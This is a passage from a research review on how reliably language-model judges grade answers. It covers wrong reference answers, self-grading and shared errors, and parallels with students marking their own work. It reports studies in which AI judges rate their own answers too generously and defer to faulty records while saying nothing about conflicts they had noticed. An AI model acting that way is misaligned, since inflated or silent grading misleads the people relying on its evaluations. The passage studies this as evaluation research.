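| GPT-5 | Random | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| | Plausible | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Random | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| | Plausible | 40.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | Random | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| | Plausible | 63.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, extended reasoning | Random | 74.6% | 94.4% |
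| | Plausible | 94.2% | 97.2% |

GPT-5 follows the reference more closely than the other judges, and it is also the least accurate when the reference is false. About 95% of its verdicts were then factually wrong under random swaps and 98% under plausible ones, compared with about half and 77% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's better result doesn't mean that it could tell true answers from false ones. Under random swaps it rejected both at almost the same rate, about 86%, and a judge that marked everything "Incorrect" would also have been right half the time. GPT-4o behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which hardly any answer could do when the reference named the wrong person. Its stored knowledge therefore often kept it from accepting a false answer but seldom led it to accept the true one. It accepted the true answer 14.5% of the time under random swaps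 and 6.3% under plausible ones.

Qwen-2.5-72B did overrule its references. When the reference was swapped for a random answer, it still accepted 77% of the true answers. General leniency explains only a little of this, because with the original reference it accepted just 14.5% of the answers that didn't match. But it also accepted almost half of the absurd answers that matched a random swap and nearly all the false answers that matched a plausible one, so it didn't reliably catch wrong references.

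All thirteen judges accepted more false answers when the swap was plausible. The effect on true answers varied by judge. A plausible swap made GPT-4o reject more of them but Qwen-3-30B reject fewer, perhaps because Qwen more often overlooked a mismatch when the two answers were close in meaning.

### Why the experiments seemed to disagree

The finance experiment and this one both suggest that judges usually reject a correct answer when the reference is wrong, which is the most important case. Krumdick's results were compatible with judges rejecting about three quarters of these correct answers, and here GPT-4o rejected 94% of them under plausible swaps.

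The apparent conflict comes mostly from candidate answers that repeat the reference's mistake. These were rare in the finance experiment, but they make up half of all gradings with a false reference in the swapped-reference study, and GPT-4o's adherence to the reference broke down on them. Its refusal to credit "Bing Russell" was scored as an error in that study, but Krumdick and colleagues would have scored it as correct.

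The references also differed in how believable they were, since Krumdick's hand-edited ones were closer to plausible swaps than to random ones. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found the same effect of plausibility outside grading. They told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and ignore an accompanying passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage implausibly contradicted that knowledge, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

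Models don't always reject absurd claims, however. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas, then asked nine models what the studies showed about the treatment. The models mostly accepted the evidence at face value. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, each model's share of "Uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average. Here the false claim came with a full trial report, and the question was about what that report showed, whereas a short reference such as "Joyce John II" comes with no supporting text.

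The prompts may have mattered as well. Krumdick's prompt stated that the reference was always correct, while the SimpleQA prompt calls it the "gold target" and doesn't explain what to do if it looks false. A firmer instruction to use only the reference narrowed GPT-4o's gap but didn't close it. A grade of "correct" can mean that an answer matches the reference or that it is true. If GPT-4o applied both meanings, that would explain why it tended to reject both candidates.

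Sun and colleagues found a similar case when they used GPT-4o to grade answers based on a passage. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference was "Yes". The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the candidate repeated this advice. GPT-4o rejected the answer because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

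### The price of obedience

A judge that follows its reference is useful when the reference is right and the judge's own knowledge is wrong or out of date. The swapped-reference study treats the reference as the final authority for this reason, since facts change and some question sets are deliberately counterfactual. But such a judge also carries nearly every error in the reference into its grades.

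The accuracy a judge loses by following wrong references depends on how many references are wrong. Suppose 5% of the references in SciQ contained plausible errors, and the judges behaved as they did in the study. The share of GPT-5's verdicts that are factually right would fall from 99.4% to about 94.5%, a loss of nearly the full 5 points. GPT-4o's would fall from 99.1% to about 95.3%, so its resistance to wrong references would preserve less than a percentage point overall. Even that overstates the benefit, because the calculation assumes that half the candidate answers repeat the reference's mistake, and those are the answers on which GPT-4o's resistance helps.

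*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case from an AI system that reviews contracts. An agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, and the AI agent under test correctly flagged the omission. But a software bug had mislabelled the agreement as compliant, and the judge followed the label and marked the agent's finding as a false alarm. The judge could have avoided this error only by recognising the missing clauses itself and accepting an answer that contradicted the label. GPT-4o's results on SciQ suggest that the second condition is harder to meet.

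### How models choose between the prompt and what they know

The newest evidence comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), in which judges had to check whether a cited internet standard was still in force, since newer standards often replace old ones. The judges could read the old and the new document, and some also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated standards, the researchers removed the replacement from the record, so that it listed the old document as in force.

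With the documents alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added the faulty record to the prompt, it caught 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. The judges made no comment on most of the citations they missed. When they were given a way to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 and the others for at most 3. At least one judge had therefore noticed some of the conflicts it hadn't mentioned.

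The judges in this experiment were shown evidence against the record, so they didn't need to rely on memory, but they still mostly deferred to the record. Shah and colleagues cite the swapped-reference study as a contrary case, in which judges often ignore a wrong reference. GPT-4o did often ignore the wrong reference when grading false answers that matched it, but not when grading true answers.

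Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, studied how a model's internal activity reflects the choice between its stored answer and a passage that contradicts it. They ran questions through four fairly small models, with and without the passage, and recorded the activity just before the answer. They then subtracted the average with the passage from the average without it to get a single direction. Adding a multiple of this direction at one layer pushed the model towards its stored answer, and subtracting it pushed the model towards the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding it raised the share of stored answers from 34% to 57%.

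The same model also followed the passage more often when it was less confident. Without any steering, it gave the passage's answer to 46% of easy questions and 64% of hard ones. More supporting context had a similar effect, raising the share from 49% to 74%. If judges work the same way, they will accept a wrong reference more often when it includes detailed working than when it gives only an answer, and more often still when the question is hard.

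Larger models tend to rely more on their stored knowledge, which fits the widening gap in the Qwen 2.5 judges. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the fact. Model size had a correlation of 0.53 with giving the memorised answer. Models also tended to give that answer more often when the statement was about a frequently mentioned country, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and 32B. The wording of the question could matter more than either, changing the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in the same model. How often a judge follows the reference under one grading prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how often it does so under another.

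Instructions have a similarly large effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 questions, each with a document containing a false statement. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick still gave it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

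GPT-4o wasn't among these five, but it was one of the eight models in the study of written reasoning. Every model in that study gave the document's answer at least 95% of the time when told to use only the document. GPT-4o can evidently repeat a false statement when the task is plainly to report what a text contains, so its refusals as a judge probably stem more from how it interprets "correct".

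Without such instructions, models have differed in how often they defer to text in the prompt. In *ClashEval* (2024), when a model's own answer was right but the passage in its prompt was wrong, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

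## What changes when the model is grading its own answer?

A judge that grades its own answer may rate it too highly because of self-preference. It may also repeat its original mistake when it checks the answer. And if a reference contradicts the answer, the judge has to abandon or defend something it has already written. Any of these can lead the judge to mark a wrong answer correct, so counting how often it approves its own answers doesn't show which one is responsible.

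### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is the difference between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) argues that this confuses bias with quality, because a strong model's answers may deserve higher scores. It proposes comparing the judge's score with a "gold" judgement that stands in for the answer's actual quality:

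self-preference = judge's score for its own answer − gold score for the same answer

Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8.5 out of 10 on average and other models' answers 7. If the gold score for the judge's own answers is 8.3, the bias is only 0.2 points, even though the 1.5-point gap looks like strong favouritism.

The choice of measure matters in practice too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge showed some self-preference. Anthropic's Opus placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, and it inflated its own scores by only 0.02. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its scores more than any other judge except Gemini Flash, but its own answers were so weak that they won only 30.2% of the time. The two GPT judges had the largest bias in ranking, although their answers came second and fourth overall, so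 the bias doesn't simply follow from writing the best answers.

When a judge grades for correctness, preferring its own answer is harmful if that answer is wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) isolated these cases by using questions with checkable answers. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did, they were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this tendency.

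Even a checkable answer key can't fully separate self-preference from shared errors. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be responding to something familiar in the text, or it may not know the right answer, which would also explain why it got the question wrong.

The self-grading results of Krumdick and colleagues have the same ambiguity. The researchers compared how often judges accepted their own wrong answers with how often they accepted other models' wrong answers. On average, judges accepted their own more often with every type of reference, including deliberately wrong references. The gap was especially large with a self-reference or no reference, and a human-written reference narrowed it.

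Part of this gap would appear even if authorship had no effect. A judge's own wrong answers are all on questions it failed, while other models' wrong answers include many on questions it can solve. Based on their scores, GPT-4o was right and Gemma 2 2B was wrong on at least 33% of the finance questions. GPT-4o could catch Gemma's mistakes on those questions by working out the answer, which it couldn't do for its own mistakes. A fairer test would compare the two sets of wrong answers only on questions the judge got wrong.

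The narrower gap with human-written references fits this explanation, since the reference supplies the knowledge the judge lacks. But some of the gap remained, so there was probably some real self-preference as well.

### When the judge writes its own reference

The judge's ability to answer the question matters even more with a self-reference. The table shows kappa for picking the correct answer from a pair, as reported in the first version of the paper by Krumdick and colleagues.

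| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: self-reference | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

A self-reference helped every judge on questions it could answer and hurt every judge on questions it couldn't. GPT-4o's drop from 0.28 (±0.15) to 0.14 (±0.17) is uncertain, and none of the other four drops is clear on its own, but all five judges did worse.

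When the judges graded one answer at a time, the loss mostly disappeared. On questions they couldn't answer, a self-reference slightly raised kappa for four of the five judges, though the revised paper has a lower figure for GPT-4o. A wrong self-reference may make a judge stricter, which does little harm when most of the answers are wrong. When a judge compares a pair, one answer is always right, and the wrong one may well resemble the judge's own mistake.

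Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested self-references on a larger scale, with eleven judges and 21 tasks. Three weaker models answered 100 questions drawn from each task. The judges answered the same questions, then graded the weaker models' answers with or without the judge's own answer in the prompt. In one example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The judge's own answer is 17 and the candidate's is 11, so a judge that sees the 17 only has to notice that the numbers differ.

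Without a self-reference, the judges approved too many answers. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, each judge's share of "correct" verdicts was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share. Self-references corrected much of this when the judge knew the answer. On questions the judge had got right, F1 scores for recognising wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97.

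Self-references made the judge's grading worse on questions it had got wrong, because it could penalise a correct answer for differing from its own. This happened even though the prompt told the judge to solve the question again and compare the result with both answers, which gave it a chance to notice a bad reference. Overall, self-references improved grading on MMLU Pro once a judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between question sets.

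Self-references also made the quality of grading correlate much more strongly with the judge's ability to answer. The researchers measured this correlation for eleven judges on three question sets, adjusting for whether the candidate was right. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases without self-references, and above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 with them.

None of this evidence comes from self-grading, and the benefit probably wouldn't carry over in full. The gains were clearest when the judge knew the answer and the candidate had got it wrong. When a model grades its own answer, this happens only if the model fails on one attempt and succeeds on another.

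### Counting shared errors

In an invented example, a model grades 1,000 of its own answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. In 90% of cases, its verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference. In the other 10%, it uses its own judgement, rejecting 5% of right answers and accepting 40% of wrong ones.

Suppose first that the reference comes from outside and is wrong 10% of the time. When the reference and the answer are both wrong, they make the same mistake 5% of the time. The expected errors are:

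- False rejections: 800 × (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 76
- False acceptances: 200 × (0.9 × 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 9

Now suppose the reference is a self-reference, a fresh attempt by the same model. If the first answer was right, the new one is wrong 5% of the time. If the first answer was wrong, the new one is wrong 80% of the time, and 70% of those wrong attempts repeat the original mistake.

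- False rejections: 800 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 40
- False acceptances: 200 × (0.9 × 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 109

| Reference | False rejections | False acceptances | Marked correct (true figure: 800) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 840 | 0.59 |
| Outside | 76 | 9 | 733 | 0.76 |
| Self-reference | 40 | 109 | 869 | 0.47 |

The self-reference is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 questions and the outside reference on 100. The self-reference makes only twice as many mistakes but causes about twelve times as many false acceptances, because most of its mistakes are on questions where the model's answer is also wrong. The model scores higher than it should when graded against the self-reference and lower than it should when graded against the outside reference.

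The general formulas are:

false rejections = R × [a × e_R + (1 − a) × f]

false acceptances = W × [a × e_W × c + (1 − a) × g]

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and a is the share of verdicts that follow the reference. The reference is wrong with probability e_R when the answer is right and e_W when the answer is wrong, and c is the chance that a wrong reference makes the same mistake as a wrong answer. The judge's own judgement has a false rejection rate of f and a false acceptance rate of g.

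A reference reduces false rejections only if e_R is lower than f, and false acceptances only if e_W × c is lower than g. For the self-reference, e_W × c is 0.56 and g is 0.40, so the model would have done better without it.

In the extreme case, the self-reference is the same answer the model is grading. The two can't contradict each other, so the model would accept nearly everything, with 4 false rejections and 188 false acceptances. Something like this may have happened in the finance experiment, since Krumdick and colleagues write that GPT-4o "uses its own responses to questions as a reference". That would help explain why the gap between its own and other answers was so large with self-references.

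An outside reference can also share the first model's errors, especially if another model wrote it. If it were wrong on 100 of the 200 questions that the first model got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 50 of them, false acceptances would rise from 9 to 53. The formulas also assume that a judge follows right and wrong references equally often, but in the experiments with swapped references, how often the judge followed a reference depended on how plausible it was.

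### How well models judge their own answers unaided

The values of f and g depend on how well a model can check its own work without help. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported early and fairly encouraging evidence on this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model assigned to "True" as its estimate that the answer was right. Answers that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Self-evaluation mostly improved with model size, but the estimates were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

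The models still tended to rate their own answers as more plausible. Models of every size were also better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about them. They also point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's. A model can therefore overrate its answers without recognising them as its own.

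Models have become much more capable since then, and they can spend far more computation on checking. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, examined how much this helps. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote 128 solutions each to problems in maths, coding and puzzles, then scored their own solutions repeatedly. For each pair of one right and one wrong solution, the researchers estimated the probability p that the wrong one would score at least as high, and split it into two parts:

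p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias, the systematic error, and the second is variance, the inconsistency between repeated gradings. If p is 0.5, both are 0.25. Averaging many scores pushes p towards 0 or 1, so the variance shrinks either way, but if p goes to 1, the model always prefers the wrong solution.

When the number of scoring rounds rose from 10 to 20, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error if scoring continued indefinitely. Even with their best method, the models picked a right solution an average of 14.3 percentage points less often than if they had always picked one when it was available. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a gap of about 9 points when choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

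One competition problem shows where such a bias can come from. It asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive and satisfy three equations, the first of which is x^(log₂(yz)) = 2⁸ · 3⁴. The base-2 logarithm of the left side is log₂x × (log₂y + log₂z), which stays the same if all three logarithms change sign. The same is true for the other two equations. So besides the solution with xyz = 576, there is another with xyz = 1/576, which is the right answer.

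GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer, 1/576, in 45 of its 128 attempts, but 67 gave 576 because the model assumed that x, y and z were all greater than 1. It scored one of these wrong solutions in isolation 20 times, and 19 of the scores were 10, the top mark. A fresh attempt used as a self-reference would have matched this wrong answer about half the time. Two random wrong attempts would have agreed at least 65% of the time, close to the 70% in the invented example, although the researchers chose this problem to illustrate a failure.

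The same solution scored much lower when the model graded it alongside three others, getting a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one of these groups, three solutions gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The model detected the disagreement, found the faulty assumption and gave the three wrong solutions a 1. So a contradicting answer can expose a shared error, at least when that answer is right and the prompt leaves open which one is correct, unlike a prompt that presents a reference as correct.

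Using a different model as the judge also changed the errors. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's own solutions, the ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in maths and from 0.23 to 0.13 in coding. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, so the drop doesn't prove that Qwen had favoured its own work. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, is a better comparison because its squared bias on the coding problems was almost the same as Qwen's. Qwen and Gemma still disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with Qwen right on 6.2% and Gemma on 7.7%. A different judge of similar quality therefore won't repeat at least some of a model's checking errors.

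### When something contradicts the answer

Without outside feedback, models often keep their wrong answers when they review their own work. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models review and revise their own answers this way for up to five rounds. On multiple-choice questions, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept their right answers and most of their wrong ones. When the models wrote free-form answers, the first rounds fixed many mistakes, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

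Contradiction from an outside source has a much stronger effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and could change its answer. The researchers made up both the advice and the accuracy.

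When advice contradicted Gemma 3 12B's first answer, the model changed that answer 85.0% of the time if it was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. In a separate test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. The model changed these planted answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so simple copying doesn't explain why it tended to keep visible answers.

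The researchers also calculated how much the advice should have mattered. If the model's confidence in its answer is p and an adviser with accuracy q disagrees, the confidence should become:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If a model has a confidence of 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a drop that large would lower the model's confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. When the answer was visible, contradicting advice still had about twice the proper effect, but seeing the answer raised confidence by about 0.21. Together, these two effects would leave the model's confidence at about 0.67, so it would keep its answer.

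Gemma could therefore look stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether it could see its own answer. With its answer hidden, it overreacted even to worthless advice. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, yet Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. GPT-4o also favoured answers it could see and gave too much weight to contradiction, but the smaller DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice. Kumaran and colleagues tested only models that are now old, and newer ones may weigh advice better.

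Sometimes the contradiction is only a notice that the earlier answer was wrong. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gave models this notice without showing them the answer, whether or not the answer had really been wrong. The models had to choose a different one. To allow for random changes, he also ran a version in which the prompt stated that the response had been lost in transmission. He then calculated:

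normalised change = (change rate after the notice − change rate after the neutral message) / (100% − change rate after the neutral message)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after the notice, it scores 0.5. Even the best models, which included models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only about 0.5, changing their answers half as often as they should have. A model that can't see its earlier answer has to work out what it would have been, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is stubborn.

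The models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of at first. Among the models whose probabilities Ackerman could read, most usually switched to their original second choice. This is sensible after a true notice, and nearly all of these models did better than chance on questions they had got wrong the first time. But after a false notice, following the instruction means giving up a right answer.

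A judge with a wrong reference, however, can see both the answer and a specific alternative, and its prompt may state that the alternative is always correct. Such a reference would correspond to an adviser with 100% accuracy in the latitude experiment, so a judge that believed the prompt would have to accept the reference every time.

### Its own answer against a wrong reference

The finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues appears to be the only direct test of models grading their own answers against wrong references supplied from outside. The judges still accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models', so self-preference or shared errors persisted to some extent even when the reference contradicted the answer. The researchers discuss the difference between own and other answers only for false acceptance, so it is unclear to what extent judges still accepted their own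 correct answers when the reference was wrong.

The grading prompt was the same whoever had written the response, so a judge could recognize its own answer only from the text. This was closer to the hidden answers in the latitude experiment, where Gemma deferred to the wrong reference most of the time. A judge that grades its answer later in the same conversation can see that it wrote the answer, and would probably resist a wrong reference more often. No experiment seems to have compared the two situations with the same answers and references.

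Resisting the reference can add more errors than it removes. Suppose that seeing its own answer makes the model in the invented example follow the outside reference in 50% of cases instead of 90%. False rejections fall from 76 to 60, but false acceptances rise from 9 to about 41, because the model now relies more on its own lenient judgement. This change reduces total errors only if more than about 15% of the references are wrong. If only half of the model's answers were right, that threshold would be about 43%.

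## How do students mark their own work against an answer key?

Students who test themselves from a textbook do much the same thing as a model that grades its own answer against an outside reference. They write an answer from memory, look at the correct one and decide whether theirs deserves credit. The experiments described here all gave students correct keys, so they show how people treat their own answers when a correct key contradicts them, but not how people react to an incorrect one.

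### Marking definitions from memory

Later studies followed the design that Katherine Rawson and John Dunlosky used in *Improving students' self-evaluation of learning for key concepts in textbook materials* (2007). Rawson and Dunlosky had 56 college students study definitions of terms such as adaptive thermogenesis, in which the body uses energy to produce heat because of cold or overeating. The students then saw each term alone, recalled what they could of its definition and judged their answer. Half of them could see the correct definition while judging.

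Students who judged their answers without seeing the correct definition were overconfident, especially about answers that were completely wrong. Seeing the definition reduced their overconfidence and improved their later recall, according to ASCB's *Encouraging Students to Monitor and Control their Learning*, a guide for university teachers. But even with the correct answers in front of them, the students still gave full or partial credit to 43% of their completely wrong answers, Grimaldi and Karpicke (2013) report in *Guided Retrieval Practice of Educational Materials Using Automated Scoring*.

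Some students don't use a key. In a survey that Grimaldi and Karpicke cite, 27% of those who practised recalling material said they would judge their answers by subjective feelings, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and wouldn't check them.

### Students compared with a program

Grimaldi and Karpicke built a program called QuickScore to mark students' short answers. It corrects the spelling, drops words such as "the" and "to", and looks for the remaining words of the key or their synonyms. An answer passes if it contains at least 75% of them. The program ignores how the words fit together. In an earlier experiment, it accepted "bends the lower arm at the elbow" as the function of the triceps, which actually extends the arm, because the answer contained three of the key's four content words.

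In the main comparison, 34 students at Purdue University learned 18 facts about muscles. After typing each answer, they saw it below the correct one and clicked "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". QuickScore marked the same 1,495 answers. Two people also marked them, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers counted partially correct answers as incorrect because QuickScore gives no partial credit.

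| | Students | QuickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human markers | 72% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| False acceptance | 42% | 18% |
| False rejection | 8% | 26% |

These rates imply that the students marked about 62% of their answers as correct, when only 40% were. QuickScore's total, about 41%, was nearly right only because its two kinds of error almost cancelled out.

The 43% and 42% figures measure different errors. Rawson and Dunlosky's 43% is how often students gave any credit to answers with nothing right in them. The later 42% is how often they gave full credit to answers that were less than fully correct, many of which may have been half right.

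A formula from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell a signal from noise, can separate a marker's skill from leniency:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of incorrect answers accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the marker is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The students score 1.41 − (−0.20), or 1.61, and QuickScore scores 0.64 − (−0.92), or 1.56. This rough calculation, from pooled and rounded rates, suggests that the students were about as good as the program at telling the answers apart, but much more willing to give credit.

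Their kappa was lower because about 60% of the answers weren't fully correct, and lenient marking causes more errors when fewer answers are correct. With the same error rates, the students would have been more accurate than QuickScore on any set where more than about 57% of the answers were correct.

For someone trying to learn, leniency is probably a worse fault than strictness. In two earlier experiments, QuickScore graded students' answers, and once it marked a fact as correctly recalled, that fact came up only twice more. Two days later, students remembered 28% to 53% of the facts that the program had accepted too early, compared with 79% to 88% of those it had at first wrongly rejected, which they had practiced more. Some of this gap may reflect how hard the facts were, since students are more likely to give faulty answers about hard ones.

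### Lacking a key and misusing one

Rawson and Dunlosky offered two explanations for why students mark their own work poorly. The first is that students lack a standard, so they have to rely on cues such as how much they recalled, which is a poor guide to whether their answer is right. The second is that students have limited skill in using a standard, so they make mistakes even when they can see the right answer.

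Nederhand, Tabbers and Rikers (2019), in *Learning to calibrate*, used Dutch translations of the same texts to repeat the experiment with 122 psychology students. The 62 students in one group saw the correct definitions, and the other 60 didn't. Each recalled definition could earn 0, 0.5 or 1 mark, and the researchers compared the students' marks with their own in two ways:

calibration error = average of |student's mark − actual mark|

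overconfidence = average of (student's mark − actual mark)

Suppose a student gives four definitions marks of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the actual marks are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The differences are 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, so the calibration error is 0.5 and the overconfidence is 0.25. Overconfidence is smaller because the one harsh mark partly offsets the two generous ones.

When students could see the correct definitions, their average error was 0.19 and their overconfidence was 0.06, compared with 0.28 and 0.13 when they could not. Half the sum of the two measures is the credit that students wrongly gave themselves, and half the difference is the credit that they wrongly withheld. By this calculation, the key reduced wrongly given credit from about 0.205 to 0.125 marks per definition, while wrongly withheld credit hardly changed, from 0.075 to 0.065.

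So the lack of a standard accounts for roughly 40% of the undeserved credit. Students still gave themselves the rest while looking at the correct answer, as the second explanation predicts.

Nederhand and colleagues emphasize the gains of weaker students, but their statistical tests don't show that these students gained more than others. Stronger students were more accurate with or without the key. That also fits the second explanation, since someone who barely understands a definition will struggle to see which parts matter.

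### Memory, leniency and motive

Dunlosky and colleagues suggested in 2011 that students misread the correct answer in front of them because marking overloads working memory. Students have to keep track of which parts of the key they have found in their own answer. Grimaldi and Karpicke tested this by having each student learn two lists. For one of the lists, they printed in red the words in the key that were missing from the student's answer.

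Agreement with the human markers rose from 69% to 74%, which could easily be chance. False acceptance fell from 48% to 36%, which wasn't quite significant, and false rejection rose significantly, from 5% to 11%. The students' d′ went from about 1.7 to 1.6. The red words seem to have made them stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Grimaldi and Karpicke conclude that students are biased towards giving credit. They also argue that limited memory should lead students to give too much credit as often as too little. This argument is less convincing, because a student who forgets part of the key is likely to miss its absence from the answer and give too much credit. The red words, which marked what was missing from an answer, are better evidence against the memory explanation, although they did not flag false statements.

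Students may also overrate their work to protect their self-worth, or give themselves credit for effort, according to *Accuracy in student self-assessment*, a review of research from schools by Brown, Andrade and Chen (2015). The review includes a study by Philip Sadler and Eddie Good, who taught 101 pupils in four middle-school science classes to grade tests, as the Harvard Gazette reported. The pupils' self-assigned grades had a correlation of 0.98 with the teacher's, yet all 24 pupils in the self-grading group gave themselves higher grades than the teacher did.

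Those two results are compatible because if every pupil adds five points to their own grade, every grade is too high but the ranking stays the same. Yeadon's physics judges showed a weaker version of this effect in the opposite direction when they had false solutions.

It's still unclear how much of the leniency in the definition experiments comes from students favouring themselves. The students marked only their own answers, and the researchers compared their marks with those of trained markers. Students might be just as generous with a stranger's definitions. The evidence on models' self-preference has a similar weakness.

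### Splitting the key into ideas

If the difficulty is comparing two texts, a more explicit key should help. Dunlosky and his colleagues tried this in 2011 with a key that numbers the ideas an answer has to contain, so a student only has to look for one idea at a time. For "proactive interference", the ideas are that (1) stored information (2) interferes with learning (3) something new. An answer such as "old memories make it harder to learn" has the first two ideas but doesn't mention that the material is new.

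Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of key with 127 students in *Improving calibration over texts by providing standards both with and without idea-units*. Students given numbered ideas had an average error of 0.20 and an overconfidence of 0.06, compared with 0.24 and 0.14 for those given whole definitions. Split as before, these figures show that wrongly awarded credit fell from 0.19 to 0.13 with the numbered key, while wrongly withheld credit rose from 0.05 to 0.07. The numbered key made students more accurate overall, but some of the change again came from stricter marking.

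The numbered key's benefit is also no larger than the difference between two groups of students. In the 2019 experiment, students with ordinary whole definitions had an error of 0.19 and an overconfidence of 0.06, as good as the results of students with the numbered key here. Both experiments used the same texts and the same type of student. However, the 2019 group remembered more of the definitions, earning 66% of the marks compared with 56%, which may have made their marking easier.

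Brown and colleagues found that school students judged their work more accurately when the task was simple and the criteria were specific and concrete. In the studies they reviewed, students' self-ratings mostly had a weak to moderate correlation with teachers' ratings and test scores, seldom above 0.60.

Some kinds of answer are much harder to check this way. Zamary, Rawson and Dunlosky (2016), in *How accurately can students evaluate the quality of self-generated examples*, asked students to judge examples they had made up to illustrate a concept. The students judged them poorly, and feedback didn't help. An example can illustrate a concept in many ways, so a student can't check it just by looking for matching words.

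### What students take away from a key

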